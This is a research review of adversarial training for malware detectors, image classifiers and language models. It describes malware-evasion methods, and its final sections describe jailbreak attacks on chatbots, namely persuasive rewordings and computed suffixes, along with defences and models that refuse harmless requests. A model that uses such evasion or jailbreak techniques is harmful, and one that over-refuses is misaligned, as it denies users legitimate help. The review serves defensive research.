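Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, revised the method and called it GreedyBlock. For each file it alters, it does the following:

1. Multiply the file size by the budget to get the number of bytes to change, and divide them into one to five equal blocks. A 400,000-byte file with a 1% budget and four blocks would have 1,000 changed bytes in each.
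2. Use integrated gradients to place the blocks where they influence the answer most.
3. Fill the blocks with random values.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss for the embeddings in the blocks, move them in the direction that raises the loss, and replace each with the nearest embedding of a real byte value.
5. Repeat step 4 up to ten times, stopping early if the detector already gives the wrong answer.

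Greedy scatters its changes through the file. GreedyBlock changes continuous blocks, which look more like the insertions Disp and Kreuk make, although GreedyBlock overwrites existing bytes instead of adding new ones. Lucas and colleagues also hoped that training on blocks would teach the detector to base its answer on larger parts of a file, so that an attacker would have to change more of it.

For the same reason, they added dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's inputs or internal values to zero during training. They also made two changes to protect ordinary detection. GreedyBlock alters only one file in each training batch, whereas Greedy altered half, and it trains for up to three passes with budgets as low as 0.25%.

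The researchers trained 375 detectors, one for each combination of five budgets, five dropout levels for the input, five for a later layer, and one to three passes. They defined a detector's robustness as 100% minus the success rate of the most successful attack. The table compares the most robust GreedyBlock detector with the most robust ones from earlier methods. The Disp and Kreuk columns use the 5% budget, and the last column gives the paper's computation times, converted to days.

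| Training | IPR success (%) | Disp success (%) | Kreuk success (%) | Robustness (%) | Malware detected (%) | Computation (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 99 | 95 | 1 | 96 | – |
| IPR | 7 | 88 | 94 | 6 | 96 | 341 |
| Disp | 13 | 11 | 71 | 29 | 93 | 117 |
| Kreuk | 19 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 87 | 6 |
| All three attacks | 13 | 21 | 33 | 67 | 91 | 173 |
| Greedy | 30 | 79 | 70 | 21 | 76 | 2 |
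| GreedyBlock | 10 | 16 | 17 | 83 | 96 | 11 |

The paper's summary figures are gains of 54% in robustness and 7% in accuracy, with 91% less computation. Both gains are in percentage points, measured against the average of the five earlier methods. That average includes detectors trained on a single attack, which naturally do badly when robustness is measured by the worst result across three attacks. Greedy's figures also match the 2023 detector after only 10,000 of 55,000 batches, before its detection rate had recovered to 86%.

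Training on all three attacks is a fairer comparison. The model trained on GreedyBlock was 16 points more robust than the one trained on all three, detected 5 points more unaltered malware and used 94% less computation. Most of the gain in robustness was against Kreuk, the attack GreedyBlock imitates most closely. Against IPR, and against Disp at its three budgets, the advantage was 2 to 5 points, or a few of the 100 test files. Training on IPR alone still gave the best protection against IPR.

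The 173 days of computation cover only the winning detector, and would take little more than a day of elapsed time if shared evenly among 140 processes. Attacking all 375 detectors to find the winner took several months.

### What made GreedyBlock work

In this experiment, training on broken files protected the detector against working attacks better than training on working files did. One reason may be that the detector never runs the program. If its weakness is that short runs of bytes can mislead it, a broken file can expose that weakness as well as a working one. The working attacks, Disp and Kreuk, lengthen the file and could change up to 5% of it, while GreedyBlock, which produces the broken files, overwrites bytes in place and could change at most 3%. The result therefore can't be explained by GreedyBlock's possible changes including all of theirs.

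The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the shape of the changes, because nobody trained a version on scattered bytes with the same dropout, smaller share of altered files and additional passes. The earlier detectors, which had trained on working attacks, also didn't get dropout or three passes. Retraining them with both would show whether broken files are better or whether GreedyBlock had a better training procedure.

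An appendix to Lucas and colleagues' 2024 paper compares the settings and comes closest to separating the causes. Detectors trained with dropout but no altered files (a budget of zero) had low robustness, so the altered files were necessary. High dropout on the input tended to reduce robustness, although dropout was added to increase it.

GreedyBlock's lead may also be partly luck, because the researchers picked the best of 375 detectors using the same 100 files on which they reported its result. Testing the chosen detector on new files would correct for this. A smaller experiment on AvastNet, another network that reads raw bytes, partly answers the concern. The best of about 100 GreedyBlock detectors reached 88% robustness according to the results table, although the text gives 71%. The best detector trained with an earlier method reached 1%, but the comparison included only IPR and Disp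 training, and the Kreuk attack defeated both.

All three test attacks depend on gradients, so the detector may resist them only because its gradients have become useless to them, as with Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier. Lucas and colleagues checked whether training on blocks had left the detector vulnerable to very small changes. They altered the one to five most influential bytes in 214 attacks, and none fooled the GreedyBlock detector.

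### Predicting robustness without the full attacks

Testing a detector was almost as burdensome as training it. The 2023 test procedure took about 17 days of computation per detector, mostly for IPR and Disp. Lucas and colleagues therefore looked for robustness proxies, quantities that are faster to measure and that predict how a detector will do against the full attacks.

Some proxies measure how the detector's output depends on individual bytes. They include the size of its gradients, how much the influence scores differ between neighbouring bytes, and how quickly the output changes when the most influential bytes are removed. Gradient size is a local version of L, the limit on how fast the score can change, from the argument for why resemblance could help. Other proxies are the success rate of the Kreuk attack, which takes about five seconds per file, and the detector's threshold and detection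 rate on unaltered files.

The researchers ran the full attacks on some detectors, fitted a linear regression from the proxies to the measured robustness, and used it to predict the robustness of the rest. They fitted it on 81 detectors and tested it on 294, and the correlation between predicted and measured robustness was 0.92. In a second trial, they excluded detectors that caught less than 80% of unaltered malware, fitted the regression on 49 of those left and tested it on 197. The correlation was 0.91.

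These figures are partly circular because Kreuk's success is one of the predictors, and robustness depends on the most successful attack, which may be Kreuk. For the best GreedyBlock detector, robustness is exactly 100% minus Kreuk's success rate at the 5% budget. Making separate predictions for IPR and Disp avoids this overlap. Their correlations were 0.96 and 0.86 in the first trial, and 0.81 and 0.79 in the second.

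A third trial used the predictions to stop training unpromising detectors early. This cut training by about 40%, but the correlation fell from 0.86 after one pass to 0.64 after two and 0.06 after three. By then only 12 detectors remained, probably with similar robustness, so the proxies were useful for removing weak detectors but not for ranking the strongest. Still, attacking only the top 10% by predicted robustness almost always found a detector as good as the best overall. This meant attacking 50 to 110 detectors, including those used for fitting, instead of 375. On AvastNet the correlation was 0.83.

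### Later tests of related methods

No later study seems to have retested GreedyBlock, but studies of related methods provide evidence on whether it beat the best possible training on working files and whether the shape of the changes matters.

In *RoMA*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a relative of MalConv to attribute malware to one of 18 hacking groups. They altered only parts of the file that should not affect how it runs, such as unused space between sections. Training with four-step PGD, a method they credit to Lucas and colleagues, gave 37% robust accuracy against a 50-step attack. Their own method, also called RoMA, reached 80% in less than half the time. It learns patterns of changes that work across many files and trains the network to represent a file and its altered version similarly. Attribution is a different task from detection, but the result suggests that training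 on working files could still have been improved considerably when GreedyBlock overtook it.

Breaking files without imitating an attack has had mixed results. The defence *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random bytes from many copies of a file, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Ponte and colleagues compared detectors with and without random deletion, using a robustness score from 0 to 1. Deletion lowered the score from 0.18 to 0.14 for MalConv and from 0.79 to 0.61 for another network, while two networks with scores near zero improved slightly. The test should have favoured deletion, because the attacks on the detectors that used it had been designed against other models.

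A mismatch in shape may also explain a failure reported in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026). The paper's detector turns each Windows program into an image. The PGD attack changes every pixel slightly, while the realistic attack, MalGuise, reroutes some of the program's function calls through added code, which changes only small parts of the image. Against the detector without hardening, PGD always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time.

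Training on PGD examples cut PGD's success to as little as 3.2% but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Training on MalGuise examples cut MalGuise's success to between 3% and 5%, but PGD still succeeded every time. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to one attack making dense changes and the other sparse ones. That fits the idea that GreedyBlock worked because its changes came in blocks. However, MalGuise's success was already low before training, so PGD training had little room to reduce it.

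GreedyBlock's protection may also depend on the 5% limit on added bytes. Ponte and colleagues used attacks that can insert megabytes of data and need only the detector's scores, not its gradients. Without any hardening, an ordinary decision-tree model using EMBER features scored 0.80 for robustness, compared with 0.18 for MalConv. Their benchmark of 30 detectors did not include GreedyBlock. Adding it would test the method against much larger insertions and show whether its robustness depends on gradients that mislead the attacker.

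## Training on one realistic attack and testing on another: Android malware

Broken program files can be useful training data, so training examples don't have to be realistic. Realism isn't enough either, because research on Android malware shows that a detector trained to resist one realistic attack can still fail against another that makes the same kinds of changes.

Most of this research uses Drebin features, named after a 2014 detector. These are the ones and zeros described earlier. A scanner extracts them from an app's code and its manifest, the file that lists the app's components and requested permissions. A collection of 75,000 apps can have more than 1.4 million such features, but many detectors keep only the 10,000 most informative.

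Attackers mostly add features rather than remove them, and the scanner counts even code that never runs and permissions the app never uses. If two attacks only add features to the same app, one adding *a* features and the other *b*, with *s* in common, the cosine similarity between their changes is *s*/√(*ab*). Two attacks that each add 10 features and share 3 have a cosine of 0.3. If they share none, the cosine is 0, even if a programmer would call the two edits the same kind of change.

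### Two attacks with the same capability set

McFadden and colleagues gave two attacks the same set of capabilities, so the attacks differed only in their strategy for choosing changes. The set consists of "gadgets", self-contained pieces of code that earlier researchers had extracted from benign apps. For Drebin features, there are 3,143 useful gadgets, and each adds a small group of features.

The older attack, APG, is a greedy algorithm from Pierazzi and colleagues. It calculates how much each gadget would lower the detector's malware score, inserts the best one and repeats. The newer attack, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning. A neural network receives the app's current features, picks a gadget and gets a reward proportional to the drop in the score. By training on many apps, it learns which sequences of gadgets work.

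Much of an attack's success can come from the capability set alone. In a separate test, attackers could submit each app to the detector up to 20 times and saw only its verdict. REPLICANT evaded detection 78.8% of the time and APG 65.2%, but even picking gadgets at random succeeded 59.4% of the time.

In the hardening experiment, both attacks had full access to the detector's scores. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors: two linear models (SVM and SecSVM), a random forest and four neural networks. Each went through 15 rounds of attack and retraining with one of the two attacks. The researchers then ran both attacks again on malware from the two years after the training data. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

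| Detector | REPLICANT, after training on REPLICANT | REPLICANT, after training on APG | APG, after training on REPLICANT | APG, after training on APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8 | 99.9 | 10.1 | 100.0 |
| SecSVM | 8.9 | 48.4 | 9.3 | 49.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 77.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA | 16.0 | 86.9 | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 25.7 | 51.2 | 46.6 |
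| DRMD | 7.6 | 86.4 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 62.4 | 16.3 | 35.6 |

Training on REPLICANT kept each attack's average success rate below 17%. On average, REPLICANT succeeded about six times as often against models trained on APG as against models trained on REPLICANT. The results differed greatly between models, however. APG still succeeded against HCC about half the time, whichever attack HCC had trained on, and the choice of training attack made little difference for DeepDrebin.

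The random forest, RAMDA and DRMD are the clearest examples of training that protects against one attack but not another. After training on APG, they stopped at least 80% of APG's attacks but less than a quarter of REPLICANT's, even though APG could have inserted every gadget that REPLICANT used. In theory, a later attack should be easier to stop when training allows the same changes, but only if training finds the most damaging ones. APG's greedy search evidently missed many of them.

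McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. APG always makes the same choices for a given app and detector, and tends to reuse a small group of gadgets. REPLICANT learns by trial and error, and the researchers kept every successful example it produced during training, not just those from the finished attack. The detector therefore trained on many disguised versions of each malicious app. The PDF detectors that failed against unseen attacks had also trained on a narrow range of changes.

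The experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because each procedure contributed however many successful examples it found. Training on equal numbers of examples from each procedure would separate them. It would also help to train on examples with randomly chosen gadgets, which are varied but not selected to evade the detector.

The detectors did not gain this protection simply by flagging every app. That would give an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, of only about 18% on this data, where one app in ten is malicious. In the first month after training, the average F1 score fell from 80.4% to 74.8% with REPLICANT training and to 77.3% with APG training. SecSVM's score fell much further, from 78.7% to 60.8%.

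### When the attacker gets new gadgets

McFadden and colleagues also hardened the detectors with only half of the gadgets and then gave the attacker the rest in steps. Against detectors trained on REPLICANT, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when both sides had the same half and 91.3% of the time once the attacker had the full set. Against detectors trained on APG, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

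REPLICANT succeeded only 9.9% of the time with the full set of gadgets in the main experiment, where the defender had trained with all of them. The extra gadgets are therefore dangerous mainly because they are new to the detector. Like the training gadgets, they are pieces of benign code that only add features, so the detectors probably learned to distrust the particular features that the training gadgets add, rather than added code in general. If so, a defender would need examples that share specific features with the attack, and examples that only use a similar method would help little.

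Routine retraining can also weaken the protection. Apps change over time, so defenders often retrain their detectors on newly labelled ones. When McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors with 400 labelled apps a month, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial examples to each update kept it at 0.6%. The attack did not adapt to the updated detectors in these tests, and one that did would probably succeed more often.

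Adaptation makes a large difference. Apps that REPLICANT prepared in advance against a stand-in detector evaded the real one 43.3% of the time. When REPLICANT could keep modifying each app in response to the real detector's verdicts, its evasion rate rose to the 78.8% reported above. Testing a hardened detector on a fixed set of examples, even realistic ones, is therefore a poor way to measure its resistance to an attacker who adapts.

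### Side effects of transplanted code

Transplanted code often brings other code with it. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano and colleagues measured these side effects on 100 malicious apps. They compared APG with their own attack, also called DroidBreaker, which makes much smaller edits, and with a feature-space attack that changes individual features and has no side effects. APG's software originally built only four apps, none of which ran properly. After the researchers repaired it, all three attacks always evaded both detectors.

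| Attack | Features changed, Drebin detector | Features changed, SecSVM |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-space attack | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| DroidBreaker | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| APG, planned | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| APG, actual | 20.7 | 26.6 |

APG's plan includes the features in each transplanted piece of code but not those in the code that the piece depends on. For the Drebin detector, APG planned to change five features but changed an average of 20.7, about four times as many. If all five planned features are among those that changed, the cosine between the plan and the result is about 0.5. APG altered an average of 913.5 components of each app, compared with 8.6 for DroidBreaker. Even after the repairs, 32 of 50 APG apps kept their recorded behaviour according to the paper's table (38 according to its text), compared with 46 of 50 for DroidBreaker.

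DroidBreaker avoids most side effects partly by predicting them. Its designers build a matrix E in which each column lists the features that one edit adds or hides. If t marks the chosen edits, the new feature vector is

x′ = x + Π(E t),

where Π keeps every value at zero or one. An attacker can then follow the detector's gradient through E to the edits themselves. In an example from the paper, hiding one feature looks like the best move, but the edit also adds another feature that cancels the benefit. The matrix reveals this before anyone edits the app. Pierazzi and colleagues had considered such a calculation generally infeasible, but for Drebin features a simple text search is enough to fill in the matrix.

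DroidBreaker and the feature-space attack changed equal numbers of features, which suggests that synthetic examples could come close to a realistic attack on these detectors. But two attacks can change the same number of features without changing the same ones. Scano and colleagues also did not harden a detector on either kind of example.

Based on these counts, two realistic attacks on the same app may also have little in common. An attack that changes one feature can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.22 with an attack that changes 20.7. A defender who wants synthetic examples to resemble a realistic attack must therefore choose which attack to imitate.

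These side effects also matter for the REPLICANT results. McFadden and colleagues calculated each gadget's effect on the features in advance and ran the attacks on feature vectors, without building an app each time. Strictly speaking, both attacks were therefore constrained feature-space attacks, and their realism depends on those calculations. If the calculations left out the kind of extra code that Scano and colleagues found, real apps would have more features than the vectors used for training and testing, which could make the attacks either more or less successful.

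### A competition with both kinds of attack

A competition at a 2025 machine-learning security conference tested Android malware detectors against both feature-space and problem-space attacks. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules and results. Detectors could raise false alarms on at most 1% of benign apps. In the first track, a genetic algorithm changed up to 100 Drebin features directly but could not remove some types of feature. In the second, a similar algorithm edited the apps themselves, using only edits that still let the app build. The table shows the percentage of malicious apps that each detector caught.

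| Detector | No attack | Feature-space attack | Problem-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| SecSVM | 75.4 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 75.4 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| Drebin | 77.3 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

DeepTrust did best in both tracks, although its designers did not officially enter it in the second. C-PCT, a neural network trained to keep its correct answers when its designers update it, was second to last against the feature-space attack but had the best official result against the problem-space attack. The other four detectors ranked in the same order in both tracks. With only five detectors, this is weak evidence that one test can substitute for the other.

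The feature-space attack was harder for every detector, so it worked as a pessimistic test, but it was too pessimistic to show how large the problem was. DeepTrust lost about three quarters of its detections in the feature-space track and almost none in the second track. Part of that gap may be due to a weak search in the second track, where every attempt required building and scanning a new app.

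DeepTrust trained on adversarial feature vectors rather than modified apps. Its training algorithm changes up to 100 features at a time, choosing those to which the model's error is most sensitive, and follows rules about which features an attacker can remove. Its strong result on real apps is encouraging for feature-space training, but the system also passes each app through a sequence of differently trained networks and trains one of them on softened labels that lie between "benign" and "malicious". The adversarial training or either of these other elements could explain the result.

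Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested the elements separately only against the feature-space attack. With 25 changes allowed, adversarial training on its own raised one network's detection rate from 15.3% to 31.4%. It also raised the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 1.1%, so some of the gain may come from the network flagging more apps overall. Testing the same network on the modified apps, with and without adversarial training, would show whether the training helps there too.

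Training with large changes and many repetitions sometimes cut detection of unaltered malware below 50%. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues suspect the examples had become too unrealistic to learn from. The PDF experiments suggested a similar problem, in which an unrestricted attack erased the evidence that a file was malicious.

### Realistic changes without real files

None of these Android studies trained the same detector on both synthetic and realistic examples. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues made a similar comparison for Windows malware using AutoRobust, the reinforcement learning system that hardened their antivirus model. The model takes sandbox reports as input, which list details such as the files a program opened and the system functions it called.

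AutoRobust edits these reports instead of the programs. Running each modified program would take 150 seconds, and hardening requires between 50,000 and 200,000 modifications in each of 15 rounds. Even with 50,000 modifications per round, this would take about three and a half years. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate an average of seven years with real programs, compared with 45 hours with reports. They point out that this gives defenders an advantage, because a defender only needs the features that a working program would have, while an attacker needs the program itself.

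To keep the reports realistic, AutoRobust makes only changes that an attacker could make without access to the program's source code. It can add any kind of entry, because a program can always do more than it needs to. It can rename a file, but must then change that name everywhere in the report. It cannot replace system functions or remove anything. The researchers confirmed on a handful of programs that such changes were possible without breaking the malware.

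With up to 1,000 changes allowed per report, attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the ordinary model, 72.2% after training on gradient-based examples, and 0% after training with AutoRobust. With 2,000 changes allowed, the success rates were 80.2%, 71.8% and 1.6%, respectively. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99% in every case.

This is strong evidence that feasible changes can make better training data than gradient-based ones, even if nobody builds the corresponding programs. But the test favoured AutoRobust, because the new attacker trained for it used the same method and the same permitted changes as the attacker in training. The REPLICANT experiments show that robustness can collapse when either the method or the set of permitted changes is different. An attack on AutoRobust's model with a different search method, or with a kind of edit outside the permitted set,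 would be a harder test.

### Detectors that added code cannot fool

If an attacker can only add features, a defender can design a monotone detector, whose malware score never falls when features are added. An ordinary detector might give a malicious function call 3 points and each of several harmless features −1 point. An attacker who adds four of those harmless features brings the total down to −1, and the app passes as benign. A monotone detector gives no feature negative points, so adding them would not lower the score.

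Gimenez and colleagues prove that a monotone detector resists every attack in a capability set, however large the attacker's changes are, if those changes can never lower a feature value. They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one if its features are suitably converted. For example, when an attacker swaps one system call for an equivalent one, the sum of the two counts stays the same, so a detector can safely use the sum.

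Finding such combinations by hand is difficult, so Gimenez and colleagues propose ERDALT, a system that learns them from examples of attacks. This makes the system dependent on its training data again, and the guarantee no longer holds if an attacker uses a change that the examples didn't include.

For Android, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built a monotone detector called MalSets that needs no examples of attacks. It works as follows:

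1. A text encoder turns the name of each feature in the app into a list of numbers, so the detector can also handle features that did not exist during training.
2. A small neural network converts each list into 200 new numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest value found among all the app's features. Adding a feature can raise this maximum but never lower it.
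4. A final layer multiplies the 200 maxima by weights that cannot be negative and adds up the results.

None of the five attacks in the study evaded MalSets, even with up to 100 pieces of added code. REPLICANT was not among the five, but the guarantee covers it too because it only adds features.

Monotone detectors are less accurate because harmless features cannot count in an app's favour. Over 30 months of new apps, MalSets had an average F1 score of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the restriction on its weights. Two other monotone designs lost more. An earlier one, based on decision trees, scored 23.9%, compared with 38.1% for a similar detector without the restriction. Making DeepDrebin monotone reduced its score from 37.5% to 13.1%. MalSets performs about as well as an ordinary DeepDrebin while resisting every additive attack.

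Herzog and colleagues also tested whether regular retraining could achieve the same thing. They applied APG to all new malware and let the detectors learn from 400 labelled apps each month, including modified ones. For the unrestricted version of MalSets, APG's success fell from about 97% to about 25%, and the F1 score under attack was 36.7%, almost as high as MalSets's. When the attacker also disguised apps well enough that they weren't picked for labelling, the score fell to 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%. The unrestricted detector had also learned from the same attack it faced, so a different strategy might have succeeded more often.

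The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot remove features. DroidBreaker partly gets around this by hiding features from the scanner. For example, it can encrypt a web address or disguise a function call that the app still uses. Herzog and colleagues exclude such edits from their threat model. To resist these edits, a defender would need features that an attacker cannot hide, or training examples in which features have already been hidden this way.

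## Tests on image classifiers and language models

PGD nearly always produces a valid picture when applied to an image, but an attacker who can only change what a camera sees can't make most of the changes PGD computes. Language models have a similar problem because they turn words into vectors before processing them, and most vectors don't correspond to any word. Researchers in both fields have run the same kind of experiment as security researchers, training models on perturbations that are quick to compute and testing them on attacks that somebody could carry out.

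### Whole-image changes and patches

The usual image attack changes every pixel slightly. The limit on each change, ε, is measured on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, so an ε of 8 allows changes of up to about 3%. People seldom notice such changes, but an attacker needs access to the digital image to make them. An attacker without that access can put a sticker on a road sign or wear glasses with printed frames, which affects only a small part of the picture but can change that part completely.

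Suppose PGD changes every pixel value in an image by 8 and a sticker changes 5% of the values by 100. The sticker's perturbation is almost three times as long, because 100 × √0.05 is about 22, compared with 8 for PGD. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations is at most √0.05, or about 0.22, even if every change under the sticker has the same sign in both. Neither attack could produce the other's perturbation, since PGD can't change any value by 100 and the sticker can't change the other 95% of the image.

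### Training on rectangles

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether standard adversarial training also protects against physically realizable attacks. Tong and Vorobeychik had also worked on the PDF study, where synthetic training did fairly well. The models recognised either the faces of ten people or 16 kinds of US road sign. The attacks put computed patterns on eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the picture, on stickers on stop signs, or on a square patch designed to work on many images.

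The researchers simulated all of these attacks by changing pixels within a fixed area, without printing anything. Strictly, these are constrained feature-space attacks. They are somewhat stronger than real attacks, because a real attacker has to cope with printing and changing viewpoints.

Standard adversarial training did poorly against the eyeglasses. The most robust model recognised fewer than 40% of faces under strong attacks. It also recognised fewer than 70% of unaltered faces, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary model. To check whether the training itself had failed, Wu and colleagues tested the models against PGD with an ε of 8. The ordinary model's accuracy was 0%, while one of the adversarially trained models reached 74%. The training had worked against PGD, so the poor results more likely came from the mismatch between PGD and the eyeglass attack.

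They then changed the attack used in training:

1. Slide a grey rectangle across the image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Run PGD inside the rectangle only, allowing changes of up to half the pixel scale.
3. Train on the result with the correct label.

The rectangle covered about 10% of each face image and 5% of each sign. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best version of each method.

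| Training | Stop signs with stickers | Faces, patch covers 5% | Faces, patch covers 10% | Faces, patch covers 20% | Road signs, patch covers 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 58.6 |
| PGD on every pixel | 42.5 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 23.5 | 70.2 |
| Rectangles | 90.5 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 81.2 | 88.4 |

Whole-image training helped somewhat on road signs but did harm on faces with small patches. Wu and colleagues seem to have chosen the best settings using the same images on which they report results, and there were only 40 stop signs. Still, a 48-point lead is about 19 signs, which is too many to attribute to a lucky choice of settings.

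Training on rectangles protected against eyeglass frames much better than the standard methods did, even though the frames aren't rectangular. It also protected against patterns shaped like triangles and hearts. The training examples had to share the attack's broad form, a compact area with large changes, but didn't have to match its outline. GreedyBlock's blocks of bytes resembled real insertions in the same loose way. The protection was still weaker against large patches, with accuracy falling to 24.2% when the patch covered 25% of the face.

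The protection came with lower accuracy on unaltered road signs. The version that did best on stop signs recognised 92.5% of them, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary model. Against whole-image PGD with an ε of 4, the rectangle-trained face models were no better than the ordinary one, with accuracies of 0.4% to 3.4%. The road sign models improved from 62% to between 77% and 80%. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between dense and sparse changes in malware images.

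### Printed patches and clothes

Most later physical tests involve object detectors, which locate people or things in a picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences, including several that find a patch and erase it, using printed patches and 540 frames from a phone camera. Defences that worked on digital images generally worked on printed patches too, which gives some support to simulated tests like Wu and colleagues'. One exception was PAD, which did well on digital images but fell behind other defences on the camera frames because it tended to mistake people for patches.

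Patches may also be too easy a test of a defence. According to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), designers of earlier physical defences had tested them only on patches. An attacker can instead cover a whole outfit with a computed pattern. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), such a pattern cut an undefended detector's average precision at finding people from 88.52% to 0.03% in digital tests. The study also tested defended detectors, including adversarially trained ones, and had two people wear the clothes. One set defeated several of the defences. A training attack limited to small areas would leave out most of the changes such clothes can make to an image.

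### Embeddings that match no text

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding (a learned vector) for each one, much as MalConv does for bytes. The lookup table has one vector per token, so only a limited set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions corresponds to text. A gradient attack on the embeddings moves them away from those points, producing vectors that the model can process but that no typed text would produce.

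*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) tests how far such perturbations are from real edits by matching each perturbed vector to the token with the most similar embedding. The vectors had moved substantially, but the closest tokens were still those of the original prompt. By contrast, an attacker who has to type must replace or add whole tokens.

Defenders use embeddings because searching through text is slow. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, works as follows:

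1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal, and convert the request into embeddings.
2. Run about ten steps of PGD on the embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely.
3. Adjust the model so that the perturbed request makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations too, so that the model stays useful.

Steps 3 and 4 minimise

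log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(refusal | x + δ) − log P(normal answer | normal prompt),

where x is the embedded request and δ the perturbation.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead perturbs the activations inside the network. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives the rationale that inner layers represent concepts more abstractly, so robustness there may last longer than robustness to changes in the input. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version that perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, using 16 gradient steps to search for the perturbations.

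### Training on embeddings, text or both

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, compared these methods with training on real text. Their text examples are harmful requests that another language model has reworded to be more persuasive. They also combined the two, by rewording a request and then perturbing the embeddings of the new wording. The possible training examples are then

{x′ + δ : x′ is a rewording of x, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

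The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The attack columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, so one request is worth 2.5 points. The suffix attack appends a string of computed tokens. The "any attack" column counts a request as a success if at least one of seven tests succeeded on it. The last column gives the percentage of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests, from a test called XSTest, that the model answered.

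| Training | Reworded requests | Computed suffix | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 25.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Activations (LAT) | 30.0 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| Reworded text | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Embeddings and text separately | 2.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Embeddings of reworded text (MixAT) | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

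Training on embedding perturbations protected against real prompts, although nobody could have typed the training examples. It worked better against suffixes than against rewording, perhaps because suffix attacks also use the model's gradient. Training on reworded text nearly eliminated rewording attacks but left the model vulnerable to suffixes. Protection was similarly narrow in the PDF and Android studies. Training on text alone gave worse results on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where at least one attack succeeded on every request, compared with 82.5% of requests after embedding training and 7.5% with MixAT.

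Containment partly explains why the combination did so well. Small perturbations of one prompt can't reach a different wording, so applying them to many wordings covers much more of the space.

Cost is a weaker argument for synthetic examples here than in malware detection. Rewording all the training requests cost less than a dollar, and training on them cost about $9 in total, compared with $11 for MixAT and $20 for CAT, which trained for longer. Only the suffixes were expensive. Adding a few to MixAT raised its cost to about $80 and reduced the share of requests on which any attack succeeded from 15% to 7.5%, a difference of three requests.

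The timing of the attacks also mattered. When Dékány and colleagues made all of MixAT's adversarial examples in advance, against the original model, instead of attacking the current version throughout training, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B. In the hardening study, all the adversarial examples used to train the Windows malware detector were made in advance.

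### When a model refuses too much

A model's attack success rate means little without the rate at which it answers harmless requests, because a model that refused every request would resist every attack. The Zephyr model trained with CAT refused half of the harmless requests. False alarms caused the same problem in the tabular experiments.

Dékány and colleagues varied the share of reworded text in training, and some of the resulting models happen to answer harmless requests about equally often.

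| Training | Harmless requests answered (%) | Success of any attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 45.6 | 75.0 |
| Perturbed embeddings, 60% from reworded text | 45.6 | 5.0 |
| Reworded text only | 94.0 | 77.5 |
| Perturbed embeddings, all from reworded text | 93.6 | 12.5 |

At either level of refusal, the combination was far more robust than one kind of example alone, so extra refusals can't explain its advantage. The exact figures are uncertain because they varied between runs. Three MixAT models trained with the same settings answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the harmless requests, and repeating the attacks on a single CAT model gave success rates of 70%, 40% and 55%.

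Refusals make the LAT results hard to interpret. The LAT model in the first table answered only 38% of harmless requests and lost much of its general knowledge. Another version answered 93%, but at least one attack worked on 97.5% of the harmful requests. Dékány and colleagues found LAT difficult to tune, although a Llama3-8B model released by LAT's developers did much better. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) also states that LAT can severely reduce a model's usefulness and needs more than 150,000 training samples.

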